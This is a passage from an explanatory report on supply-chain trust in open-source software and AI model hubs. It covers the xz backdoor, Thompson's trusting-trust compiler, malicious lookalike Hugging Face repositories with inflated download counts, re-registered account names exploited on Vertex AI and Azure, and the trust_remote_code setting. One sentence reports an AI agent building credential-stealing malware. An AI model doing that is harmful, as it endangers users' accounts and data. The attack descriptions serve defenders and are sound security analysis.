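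Projects can also examine the contribution instead of the contributor. *A few relevant quotes* (rra, 2024), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, suggests that useful vetting of the xz test files would have meant asking where they came from and how Jia Tan had generated them, then reproducing them. The answer can be checked whoever gives it, but checking takes time from a second competent person, and xz barely had one. Tidelift, a firm that sells support for open-source software, surveyed maintainers after the attack. About two-thirds said they now trusted contributors less, Cybersecurity Dive reported, and about three in five were still unpaid. Being more suspicious does not reduce the overwork that made Collin glad of help.

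### Comparing a release with its source

Anyone could read xz's source code, but the distributions built their packages from an archive that didn't match it. A digital signature would not have revealed the difference. Within an hour of Freund's message, Liguori (2024) pointed out in *Re: backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that the attacker clearly had the project's signing key, and advised against trusting even its older archives.

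Reproducible builds are the usual remedy when a program may not match its source. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Independent people can then rebuild a program and compare their result with the published one, and a mismatch shows that something else went into it. In a survey of maintainers, *Maintainer Perspectives on Open Source Software Security* (Hendrick and Ramaswami, 2023) found that 56% of projects supported such builds. But Cox wrote in research!rsc's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) that approximately no one checks whether the programs in open-source systems match their source.

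Even a perfectly reproducible build would have missed the xz backdoor if it started from the release archive, since everyone would have produced the same infected library. The comparison that mattered was between the archive and the public repository. Once Freund had raised the alarm, this was easy, and anyone could see that the altered line in the build script was missing from the repository. Arch Linux, another distribution, switched to building xz directly from the repository the day before the public announcement. An attacker would then have to put the activating script in the repository too, where other developers might read it. (One of Jia Tan's earliest patches, as it happens, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.)

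### Thompson's compiler

A matching build still depends on the tools that made it. The most important is the compiler, which translates source code into a binary, a file that the machine can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in three stages how a compiler could insert a backdoor that does not appear in any source code.

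It begins with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of additional code, which it also reproduces.

Next, Thompson considers a compiler written in the language it compiles, as C compilers often are. In C, programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. The compiler's source could define `\v` simply as `\v`, which is circular but works if the existing compiler already translates `\v` to 11. To get started, the programmer writes 11 once, compiles the compiler, and then replaces the 11 with `\v`. From then on, the number appears nowhere in the source, but the binary contains it and copies it into each new version of the compiler it builds.

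Thompson then used the same trick for an attack. He changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would spot this change, so he added a second one, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the result. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source with the compromised compiler would produce another compromised compiler, which would still add the password to the login program.

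Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and added that the same attack was possible in an assembler, a loader or the hardware. Cox obtained the backdoor's code from Thompson in 2023 and got it running. It was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. In the 1970s Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy the compromised compiler. They realised something was wrong because a bug made the compiler grow slightly every time it compiled itself. As with xz, people discovered the backdoor through a side effect rather than by reading source code.

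For about two decades security specialists assumed that this attack had no defence, as Schneier (2006), in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, recalls. The answer came from Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, which summarises a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Take the simple case of a compiler that compiles itself. Call the suspect binary A and its published source s, and let T be a different compiler. Write c(s, T) for the file that results from compiling s with T. The test has two steps:

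$$X = c(s, T), \qquad Y = c(s, X)$$

X will differ from A, because T and A generate different machine code. But if A matches its source, X and A are two translations of the same source, so they behave the same way. Compiling s with X must therefore give the same file as compiling s with A, which is A itself. If Y and A are identical, A matches its source, but if they differ, A may contain something the source doesn't.

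T can contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. The defender picks T, possibly long after the attack, so an attacker would have to guess which compilers to corrupt. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. The compiler under test must have come from a deterministic process, one that always gives the same output for the same input. A pass proves only that the compiler's source is a true account of what it does, so the compiler could still be harmful if its source contains malicious code.

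### Why a downloader cannot rebuild a model

A model's weights file is more like the xz test files than the xz source code, because it is a large block of numbers that reviewers cannot read, usually with no more readable source available. In xz, only one folder held files like this, and the attacker hid the backdoor there. An uploader's record is also weaker evidence than a maintainer's. Collin could read Jia Tan's patches, but a model publisher's good record often consists of earlier weights files that nobody could read either.

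The closest thing weights have to source code is the data, training program, settings and random starting values used to produce them. Few developers publish all of these. When a developer does, others can in principle train the model again and compare the result with the published weights, but this costs roughly as much as the original training, and for a large model that is far more than its users could pay.

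The numbers would probably not match anyway. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In the usual 64-bit format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. Training requires a huge number of additions, which graphics chips do in parallel and not always in the same order. Each update starts from the result of the one before, so tiny differences grow, and two untampered runs end up with different weights. Engineers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training, but different chips and software versions may still round differently. Without exact agreement, an auditor has to decide how much difference to accept, and an attacker can try to stay within that margin.

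An auditor could instead repeat only parts of the training. Suppose a lab saves the weights at 1,000 points during a fully repeatable run, and the auditor reruns ten randomly chosen intervals, using about 1% of the original compute. The auditor would have about a 65% chance of catching the lab if it had tampered with 100 of the intervals, but only a 1% chance if it had tampered with one.

Even a perfect match would show only that the stated data and program produced these weights. Wheeler's test is valuable because programmers can read source code and find malicious instructions in it. Nobody can read all the training data of a large language model, and any harmful examples in it would produce the same harmful model on every run. Finding hidden behaviour in the finished weights is a separate problem with its own methods.

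Rebuilding is much more practical for changes made after training. Converting weights to another format, quantising them or merging two models takes little computing power compared with training, and can often be repeated exactly if the publisher names the tool, its version and the settings. A hub could redo such a conversion once and publish whether the result matches the uploaded file, so users wouldn't have to redo it themselves. For the medical model on the laptop, this could show that the GGUF file came from the medical model's weights, but not how those weights were trained.

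## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter: relying on names and download counts

People who choose a model on a hub usually have only a name, a description and a few numbers, such as download counts, to go by, whereas Lasse Collin had seen more than a year of Jia Tan's work when he handed over control of xz. In May 2026 an attacker imitated the name of an OpenAI model, copied its description and almost certainly faked the numbers to spread a password-stealing program.

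### The copied model and its script

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter on Hugging Face as `openai/privacy-filter`. It is an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). On May 7, the AI security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a different repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF documentation. The only difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

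The script began with a dummy model, made-up data and fake training output, so that it looked like an ordinary loader. It then called a function, named as if it checked the files' integrity, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it out of sight. On Windows, the command led to the installation of an infostealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sends them to the attacker. On Linux and macOS it failed without an error message. Because the command came from another website, the attacker could change what victims received without editing the repository.

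Users started the script themselves, so the attacker didn't need a flaw in anyone's software. HiddenLayer advised people who had run it on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every password and token stored on it. Stolen cookies can let a thief into an account without a password or a second proof of identity.

The repository topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face removed it after HiddenLayer reported it.

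### Why the number of victims is unknown

HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Its evidence is mostly about the likes. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had usernames made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 had usernames made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people do choose such names, but it is hard to believe that 98% of the people who liked a new model would.

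Some of these accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories with names like `DeepSeek-V4-Pro` on April 24. They contained a nearly identical script that fetched its command from the same web address. The attacker had therefore probably been at work for two weeks. HiddenLayer also found that the server behind the infostealer had supplied malware linked to a fake npm package, so the same people may be attacking both ecosystems.

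The evidence about downloads is less direct. The fake received nearly four downloads a second for 18 hours. Qwen3.8-27B, a very popular language model, had 7.52 million monthly downloads, or about three a second, according to a listing on Hugging Face's *Models* page from autumn 2026. It is implausible that a specialised tool from an unknown account attracted more interest than that on its first day. The fake's ratio of downloads to likes was not suspicious. It was 366 to one, and the ratios for the genuine-looking models on the same page ranged from less than one to more than 3,000.

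Nobody can work out the number of victims from the 244,000 downloads, because an unknown share came from automated requests. Some of the people who downloaded it presumably never ran the script, or ran it on a Mac, where it did nothing. Those who ran it on Windows had little reason to notice anything wrong.

### The name

Hugging Face requires only the combination of namespace and repository name to be unique, so anyone can call a repository `privacy-filter` in their own namespace. *TypoSmart* (2025), a study of lookalike names in package registries, attributes such names to permissive rules that let anyone register any unused name. Its Hugging Face example is `qooqle-bert/bert-base-uncased`, where a familiar model name follows an account name that looks like Google's at a glance.

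The fake Privacy Filter's account name, "Open-OSS", could only deceive people who searched for Privacy Filter or saw it on the trending list, and who thought "Open-OSS" was a plausible account for an OpenAI model. HiddenLayer calls this typosquatting, but that term refers to names that catch people who mistype, and "Open-OSS" is not a likely mistyping of "openai". *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, from the security firm Protect AI, describes an earlier account that worked the same way, `facebook-llama`. Its name combines Meta's old company name with the name of its Llama models, and its repositories ran hidden code when users loaded them. *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024), by a researcher who had used such models in security tests, puts confusion over organisation names first among the things that make these attacks feasible.

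Registries of ordinary software can look for names that differ by a character or two from a popular package. This works less well for models. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) found that small changes to a name are normal, because a model's name often describes how it differs from its relatives. In November 2026, for instance, a new account published a fake model whose files contained a program that steals credentials. It was called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, an ordinary name for a derived model. An AI agent had built the fake, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security firm JFrog. Hugging Face disabled it the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Even so, if agents can produce lookalikes, attackers can publish many of them with little effort.

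Anyone can register an unused name for free, so a plausible name shows only that nobody else had taken it. An exact match with the lab's own namespace is much better evidence that a model comes from that lab, although someone else can register a name after its owner gives it up.

### The model card

Copying someone else's model card takes a minute. The copied card described OpenAI's model largely accurately, so a careful user who compared it with OpenAI's documentation would have found that the two agreed and might have trusted the repository more.

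A good model card probably also stands out. In interviews that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023, 11 of the 12 practitioners had noticed missing or contradictory documentation. One complained that the scripts authors provide are sometimes broken, so a request to run a script was evidently not unusual. The only warning in the card was the attacker's single addition, which looked like routine set-up.

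### The download count

Hugging Face's servers produce the download count. A repository may hold one model in several formats or split it into many pieces. *Models Download Stats* explains that, to avoid counting a single download several times, the hub counts only requests for certain files, which by default include the configuration file. According to a forum answer, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, every request for such a file adds to the total, even if it retrieves only details about the file. The count can therefore rise without anybody downloading the model.

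Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* notes that its download statistics are not deduplicated by user, so one person can account for many downloads. Publishers on the Enterprise Plus plan can buy more detailed records for their own models, but someone deciding whether to download a stranger's model sees only the total.

The hub counts dataset downloads more strictly. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, it counts everything that one IP address downloads within five minutes as one download. Under that rule, one address could add about 216 downloads in 18 hours, so the attacker would have needed more than 1,100 addresses to reach 244,000. Criminals can rent that many addresses, but faking the count would have cost more.

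Even download counts that nobody has inflated are hard to interpret. Someone who fetches only the weights may not be counted, while each GGUF file counts separately. This may partly explain why repackaged models look so popular. In the autumn listing, `unsloth/flint-GGUF` had 178,000 downloads and `RecursiveSI/flint`, apparently the original, had 14,000. Users therefore can't treat a copy's higher download count as a warning sign. Outsiders can't audit the numbers either. When the all-time totals of several models fell from one day to the next, the reply in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* could only list possible explanations.

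### Likes and the trending list

Each registered account can give only one like, so 667 likes require 667 accounts. The accounts' uniform names suggest that the attacker, or someone the attacker paid, created them with a program. The price of these accounts is unknown, but it can't have been prohibitive for an attacker who hoped to steal from cryptocurrency wallets.

Hugging Face calculates the trending rank, which evidently favours recent attention over lasting popularity. EconoTimes' *Tencent model tops Hugging Face trending list with score of 316* (2026) reports that six of the top ten models on November 20 were new to the list. In the earlier autumn listing, the third-placed model had 693 likes and about 7,400 downloads, while Qwen3.8-27B came ninth with 18,600 likes and a thousand times as many downloads. This helps people discover new models, but a few hundred likes in a short time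 can also put an unknown repository near the top.

First place on the list then attracts real visitors, who add their own downloads and likes. It can also look like a recommendation from Hugging Face, which compiles the list, although in this case the attacker had probably generated most of the activity behind the rank.

### The verified badge

The badge is the hardest of these signals to fake. An organisation has to prove that it controls its web domain to get one, so an impostor would need control of OpenAI's domain to be verified as OpenAI. An attacker could presumably register and verify a new domain, but the badge would then show only that the attacker controlled that domain.

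The absence of a badge is much less informative. Very few organisations had one when Jiang and colleagues counted in 2022, so a user who avoided all the others would have ruled out most of the hub. The researchers warned that malicious users could pose as real organisations. They also described how an attacker could exploit the gaps that each new model design leaves, such as a combination of design and training data that nobody has published yet. The attacker could fill one of these gaps under a respectable-sounding name, and users would have no genuine repository to compare it with.

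### What practitioners say they rely on

The 12 practitioners whom Jiang and colleagues interviewed had several reasons for choosing models by popularity. One said that a model with many downloads "could be a good start point to try", and another said that popular models are usually maintained. They commonly chose models from leading companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they expected these firms to have cleaned their data carefully. Only three mentioned security or privacy risks, whereas ten complained about missing information and nine about models that did not perform as described. The risks they describe in the paper's quotations involve private data and harmful or biased models, not downloads that attack the computer.

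This way of choosing works well enough when the worst outcome is a poor model. The interviewees downloaded a few candidates, trained them further, tested them and compared the results, so a bad choice wasted some of their time. A malicious script does its damage during the trial, before the user can compare results. The interviews took place before most of the known attacks on Hugging Face users, and practitioners may have become more cautious since.

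For *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people across 12 private organisations, most of whom built, supplied or used language models for work. To avoid influencing the answers, the researchers asked about everyday tasks and pursued trust only when interviewees raised it. One engineer said that customers already trusted the company's older AI products, and that this trust "carries over to our new generative AI features". A good record with the older products is limited evidence about the new ones, which work and fail differently.

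The researchers list several sources of misplaced trust. People gave weight to past dealings that were no longer relevant, wrongly assumed that trust passes along a chain, or misjudged whom a third party trusts. A faked download count exploits the last mistake by making users believe that many other people already trust the repository. Balayn and colleagues also found reliance without trust, for example where an organisation had no alternative to a supplier, though such customers at least know they are taking a risk.

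Their study uses a framework from organisational psychology that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. A high download count, if genuine, is some evidence of ability, because people tend to return to a model that works. It is weaker evidence of integrity, since a model can give excellent answers while its script copies passwords.

These interviews are only indirect evidence about hubs. Forty-eight of the 71 people worked for providers of language models, and the researchers recruited through their own professional network. The organisations mostly dealt with suppliers they could identify and question, which someone who downloads a file from an anonymous account can't do.

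### The fake Qwen2 models

Another group of lookalikes appeared in September 2026. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, says that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The attacker targeted servers with graphics chips, and the malicious code ran if the servers' owners allowed remote code.

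The most popular of these repositories, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, had 28,412 downloads by October 28, nearly 90% of the campaign's total. It contained no model, and its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, which uses the victim's computer to earn money for the attacker, and disguised it as a Linux system process. Hugging Face's automatic scans did not flag it.

The repository contained no model, so good answers can't explain its popularity. The report does not establish whether the attacker faked the downloads, and servers that request the same files every time they start could also have produced many of them. The count also doesn't fall when a disappointed user deletes the files, so it includes failed trials as well as successful ones.

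Pluto warns that downloads should not be counted as infections, and the attacker's earnings support this. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, or 18 cents per download of the most popular fake. Still, there were probably some real victims. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator intervened.

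After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. An attacker whose account is removed loses a name and a download count, which are both easy to replace.

### When popularity is a reasonable guide

Users can hardly avoid taking shortcuts when they choose a model. Hugging Face had 3,273,389 public model repositories in November 2026, according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). A full-time reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 26 years, and a minute is far too short to judge a model. Popularity is at least some evidence that a model is safe. If thousands of people have used it for months, there is a fair chance that one of them would have noticed a password stealer and reported it.

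How much a high download count should reassure a user depends on how often malicious repositories reach it compared with honest ones. If *C* stands for a high count, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid C)}{P(\text{honest}\mid C)} = \frac{P(C\mid \text{malicious})}{P(C\mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of a hub's 100,000 repositories are malicious, and that 1% of the legitimate ones, 999 in all, become popular. If users and moderators catch most malicious repositories early, so that only one in 1,000 of them becomes popular, a popular repository has about a 0.01% chance of being malicious. That is a tenth of the risk of a repository picked at random. But if attackers buy fake downloads for half of the malicious repositories, 50 of them join the 999 popular legitimate ones, and the risk rises to 4.8%,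 about 48 times that of a random pick.

Relying on download counts is therefore riskiest where the counts are easy to fake, but genuine popularity can mislead people too. The npm package keyv had real users, and the ChainDrop worm reached some of them through it after an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account. Attackers also gain more by imitating a popular project, because more people are looking for it.

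A year of steady popularity is harder to fake than a sudden surge, because the attacker has to escape notice for the whole year. This helps least with new releases, when many people are searching for the model and no version of it has a long record. The genuine Privacy Filter was only a week or two old when the copy overtook it on the trending list.

With a model from a known lab, users can avoid the problem by following a link from the lab's website instead of searching the hub. They then rely on the lab to link to the right account, which is much safer than assuming that 244,000 downloads came from real people. Someone looking for a quantised medical model that runs on a laptop often can't do this, because whoever repackaged it may have no website and no reputation outside the hub.

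## Re-registered account names: relying on an address after its owner has gone

A link from a lab's own website leads to the right account only as long as the lab keeps it. If the lab deletes the account, someone else can register the name on Hugging Face and publish a different model at the same address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, showed that this also exposed customers of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which advertises its AI security assessments in the same report.

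### Two ways to take over an address

Saraf and Balassiano use an invented company, DentalAI, to explain the problem. Its model, toothfAIry, finds cavities in dental images, and other companies' software loads it as `DentalAI/toothfAIry`. In their first scenario, DentalAI deletes its Hugging Face account, and requests for the model fail with a "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a harmful model called toothfAIry. Any program that still contains the old address will download the attacker's model.

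In the second scenario, a company called Dentalligence buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the dental software keeps working and its programmers have no reason to change anything. But the redirect stops once somebody publishes a model at the old address. If an attacker does this, the software switches to the attacker's model without interruption.

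The first route gives users some warning because the model disappears for a while. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that the second is less likely to arouse suspicion. Redirects didn't always work this smoothly. *How to change your username*, a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, describes a case from 2022 in which a model's old address worked in a browser but not in the Transformers library. Though inconvenient, the failure would have prompted programmers to update the address.

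An owner can block both routes by keeping the old account open, even if it is empty. Few owners have much reason to think of this, since the risk falls on other people.

### The AI-Jacking report of 2023

The security firm Legit Security had described a version of the second route two years earlier and called it "AI-Jacking" (Security Boulevard, *Legit Discovers “AI Jacking” Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform*, October 2023). In Legit's version, renaming the account is enough to free the old name.

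Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* reports that Legit was able to register the name sberbank-ai after the organisation using it had renamed itself ai-forever. The organisation's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. According to The Information, Hugging Face replied that it automatically retired the old names of its most popular models. This had not happened with sberbank-ai, and staff added it to the list of blocked names by hand after Legit reported it.

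To find other cases, Legit collected old model names from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, and checked which ones now redirected. It found tens of vulnerable accounts and suspected there were many more, because the archive is incomplete. The title's figure of "tens of thousands of developers" is much less certain, since download totals don't measure the number of people.

### The tests on Vertex AI and Azure

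Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for building and running machine-learning models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy many Hugging Face models in a few steps. A green tick means Google has verified that a model can run on the service. Saraf and Balassiano found several models that still had this tick even though their authors had deleted their Hugging Face accounts.

They registered one of the available account names and uploaded their own model under the old model's name. The new model contained code that opened a remote-control connection to their servers. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, the code ran and gave them access to the container that hosted it, an isolated environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud.

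They repeated the test on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and again gained access to the environment running the model. Their code had the same permissions as that environment, which would have given an attacker a foothold in a customer's Azure account. They removed the harmful code after both tests. They don't describe any real attack of this kind.

The researchers also searched GitHub for programs that load Hugging Face models and checked whether the accounts named in them were still registered. They report "thousands" of exposed projects, including some well-known ones, but give no exact number. The claim is hard to check because they don't name the projects, although a public list would have helped attackers. The old addresses appeared in default settings, documentation and example notebooks as well as in working code, so some of these projects may rarely or never download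 the models.

### What each party had checked

A customer who deploys a model from Vertex AI may never visit Hugging Face. The customer trusts Google, and so trusts whatever is in its catalogue. This is the trust transfer described at the start, here between platforms. In the Vertex AI test, each party had checked something, but nobody had checked whether the model still came from the same publisher.

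| Party | What it had verified | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, when it registered the name again | No current account had this name | Nobody still relied on the old address |
| Google, when it listed the model | The original model could run on Vertex AI | The same publisher's files would stay at that address |
| The customer, when deploying the model | The model was in Google's catalogue and had a tick | Google had vetted the publisher and the files |

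Google's tick was accurate when Google awarded it, but it applied to the original files, and the service fetched whatever was at the address when a customer deployed the model. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The tick also meant less than customers probably thought. It showed only that a model could run on Vertex AI, which a model that installs malware can also do.

Microsoft's catalogue had stricter stated conditions. In May 2025, Hugging Face (2025) announced that more than 10,000 of its models were available on Azure, and that all of them had passed security scans, stored their weights as safetensors and needed no remote code. Saraf and Balassiano don't give the date of their Azure test, so it may have happened before these rules applied. The rules would make it much harder to hide a malicious program in a model, but they don't require a check on whether an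 account has changed hands. An attacker could still follow the file format rules and replace a dental model with one that misses cavities.

Users can also find a model through a second catalogue. Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and the researchers found several whose addresses a stranger could claim.

### How the companies responded

Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. An attacker could still register an account name in the gap of up to a day between scans. The next scan would then find an account under that name, so Google would also need to check whether it belongs to the original author.

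The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither they nor SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports any change by either company. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed.

Hugging Face's current rules are hard to establish. Its *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or move a repository but doesn't mention the names of deleted accounts. In the 2026 forum thread, a user who had searched the public documentation found a promise to redirect individual repositories but not renamed organisations, and couldn't tell whether Hugging Face reserves old names. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of apps hosted on model platforms, reports that people can reuse the names of deleted accounts. So most old names are probably available, except those on Hugging Face's unpublished list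 of exceptions.

The same study found a related problem with web addresses. Hugging Face creates an app's address by joining the account name and the app name with a hyphen, so the app "name" from the account "user-space" can get the same address as "space-name" from "user". An attacker can therefore take over a deleted app's address without getting its owner's account name. The researchers found 152 websites that embedded Hugging Face apps, and nine pointed to deleted apps whose addresses a stranger could claim. They consider this a minimum, because such links are hard to find with a search engine.

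### The same problem in ordinary software

In March 2016 npm gave the package name "kik" to the messaging company Kik, against the wishes of Azer Koçulu, the programmer who was using it. He responded by removing all his packages, more than 250 of them. One was left-pad, 11 lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a string. Thousands of projects depended on it, mostly without their developers' knowledge, and their builds began to fail.

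Within about ten minutes, another programmer published a working replacement under the name left-pad. It was harmless, but npm had let a stranger take over a name that thousands of projects relied on. Many builds kept failing because they depended on the exact version 0.0.3, which the replacement didn't provide. npm restored the original about two hours later, and then stopped authors from removing packages older than 24 hours without its help.

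Package registries can also put a placeholder under an abandoned name so nobody else can claim it. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, a researcher from the software-security firm Sonatype mentions these "security-holding" packages and describes the attack on models as "repo-jacking by another name".

Repo-jacking originally meant taking over abandoned addresses on GitHub. In 2013, GitHub introduced automatic redirects for renamed accounts and repositories (*Repository redirects are here!*), which created the same weakness that Legit later found on Hugging Face. GitHub now permanently retires the addresses of popular repositories when their owners rename the account. It is stricter with Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds. If an Action's repository is renamed, programs that use the old name stop with an error,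 according to GitHub's *Renaming a repository*.

Retiring only popular names leaves the less popular ones open to re-registration. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined directories of MCP servers, programs that connect AI models to outside tools and data. Of 1,379 dead links, 212 led to GitHub accounts that anyone could register again. Another 304 accounts had moved and left their old names free, though the links to them still worked.

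Attackers can also take over an existing account if its owner's email address is at a personal domain that has expired. The attacker buys the domain and receives the account's password-reset messages. In May 2022 someone did this to the maintainer of ctx, a small package on PyPI, Python's main package registry, and published versions that stole credentials. The attacker also gets the account's history and reputation, whereas a re-registered account starts out empty. In 2025 PyPI began checking for expired domains, and it no longer treats email addresses at those domains as verified.

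When a personal domain expires, software hosted on it becomes unavailable until an attacker takes over the domain. *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026), a study of the tools iPhone programmers use to install packages, argues that this outage makes domain takeovers easier to notice than attacks that exploit GitHub's redirects.

### Pinning to a commit hash

According to Legit, Hugging Face advises users to pin every model to an exact version. Git, which stores a repository's history, identifies each version by a commit hash calculated from the files and the changes that led to them. An attacker who takes over an address starts a new repository, which doesn't contain the commit that the user's program requests, so the download fails. If the attacker uploaded a copy of the original history, the request would succeed, but the user would get the original files.

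This works only with a commit hash, which must be given in full on Hugging Face. The same setting also accepts the name of a branch or a tag (a label such as "v1.0"), but a new owner can reuse that name for different files.

Pinning is uncommon. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined the February 2024 versions of 401 open-source applications that use ready-made models, and only 47 specified a model version. Some of those 47 used tags, which don't give real protection, so fewer than 12% of the applications were protected. All the projects had at least 100 stars on GitHub, and less popular ones may well pin less often. Pinning is useful even without an attacker. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classes an unpinned model as a programming fault, partly because it makes results harder to reproduce.

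Pinning a version doesn't protect someone who does it after a takeover, because they will keep loading the attacker's files. The user also relies on the hub to return the right files for the hash. *ASCENT* (2026), a machine-learning paper, describes a stricter routine. The researchers recorded a hash of each weights file for their main experiments, and their programs recalculated these hashes before loading a model and stopped if one differed. Because the researchers kept the record themselves, this check would also reveal a file that someone had altered on their own disk.

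Like npm's lock files, pinning also keeps out fixes, such as a corrected chat template or a repair to the model's code. This is probably a smaller problem for models than for npm packages, since programmers regularly find security flaws in old packages, while weights by themselves rarely need security fixes. But when a lab publishes new weights, users will find them harder to check than a package update.

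### Keeping an internal copy

Pinning doesn't help if the owner deletes the model, because the pinned version disappears too. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and checking the whole repository, then copying it to storage the user controls. The software then no longer depends on the hub, so a deletion or a new owner can't affect it.

A copy takes up storage space. *ASCENT* lists the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a medium-sized language model, at 15.2 gigabytes, and a company that keeps several versions of many models needs far more. Companies can buy software to manage the copies. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* explains how to send all of a company's model downloads through its own server by changing a few settings. This protects against a takeover only if the server keeps fixed versions, because a server that fetches the newest files from Hugging Face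 on request will also pass on the attacker's model.

An internal copy can also hide useful warnings. If a lab withdraws a model because it gives dangerous answers, programs that load it from the hub stop working, which alerts their programmers to a problem. Programs that use a company's own copy keep running, so someone at the company has to follow the lab's announcements.

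## The trust_remote_code setting: agreeing to run an author's program

Pinning a model or keeping an internal copy stops its files from changing but doesn't show whether they are safe. This matters most with remote code, the Python files that authors supply for model architectures the Transformers library doesn't support. The library runs these files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`.

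### What the user agrees to

Siddiq and colleagues use the language model DeepSeek-R1 as their example. Its repository includes a Python file that defines a new kind of configuration object, and Transformers downloads and runs this file when a user loads the model with trust_remote_code on. Such a file runs with all the user's permissions, so it can define a model's layers but also read the user's passwords, delete documents or contact a server. Much of this can happen while the model is still loading.

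Without the setting, the library stops with an error. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security firm Zafran, reproduce the message in *FaceHugger* as it appears in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It warns that the repository contains custom code, links to the file, and ends by naming the setting that lets the code run. The message is accurate, but it also shows users in a hurry how to make the error go away. Zaban and Shani describe a user who reviews the code first and agrees only after finding it safe. Some people presumably do this, but the library also runs the code for someone who just copied the setting from a model card.

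The setting applies to all of the code in a model's repository, so a user can't accept the file that defines the layers and refuse one that opens a network connection. Once the setting is in the user's program, it also covers any code the author publishes later, unless the user pins a version. Without a pinned version, a colleague who runs the same program next year agrees to run whatever code is current then, without being asked.

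Skops, a Hugging Face format for models made with the scikit-learn library, uses a more detailed form of approval. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the user is meant to list which of a file's object types Skops doesn't trust by default, review them, and approve them by name before loading the file. This gives the user something specific to judge, but the outcome still depends on how well they can judge it.

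The setting turns implicit trust in the author into a decision, but it can't make anyone check the code.

### Five hubs and 46,000 repositories

Siddiq and colleagues measured how often models come with their own code. They selected five hubs from a list of 15, choosing those that allowed custom code during loading and let the researchers collect data on every repository. They also compared the hubs' precautions as of October 2025.

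| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automatic scans | Warnings about the setting, scan results, badges |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | None documented | General guidelines only |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | None documented | Warning about the setting, after download |
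| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | No automatic checks | A question before loading; a reminder that models are programs |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review each contribution | None |

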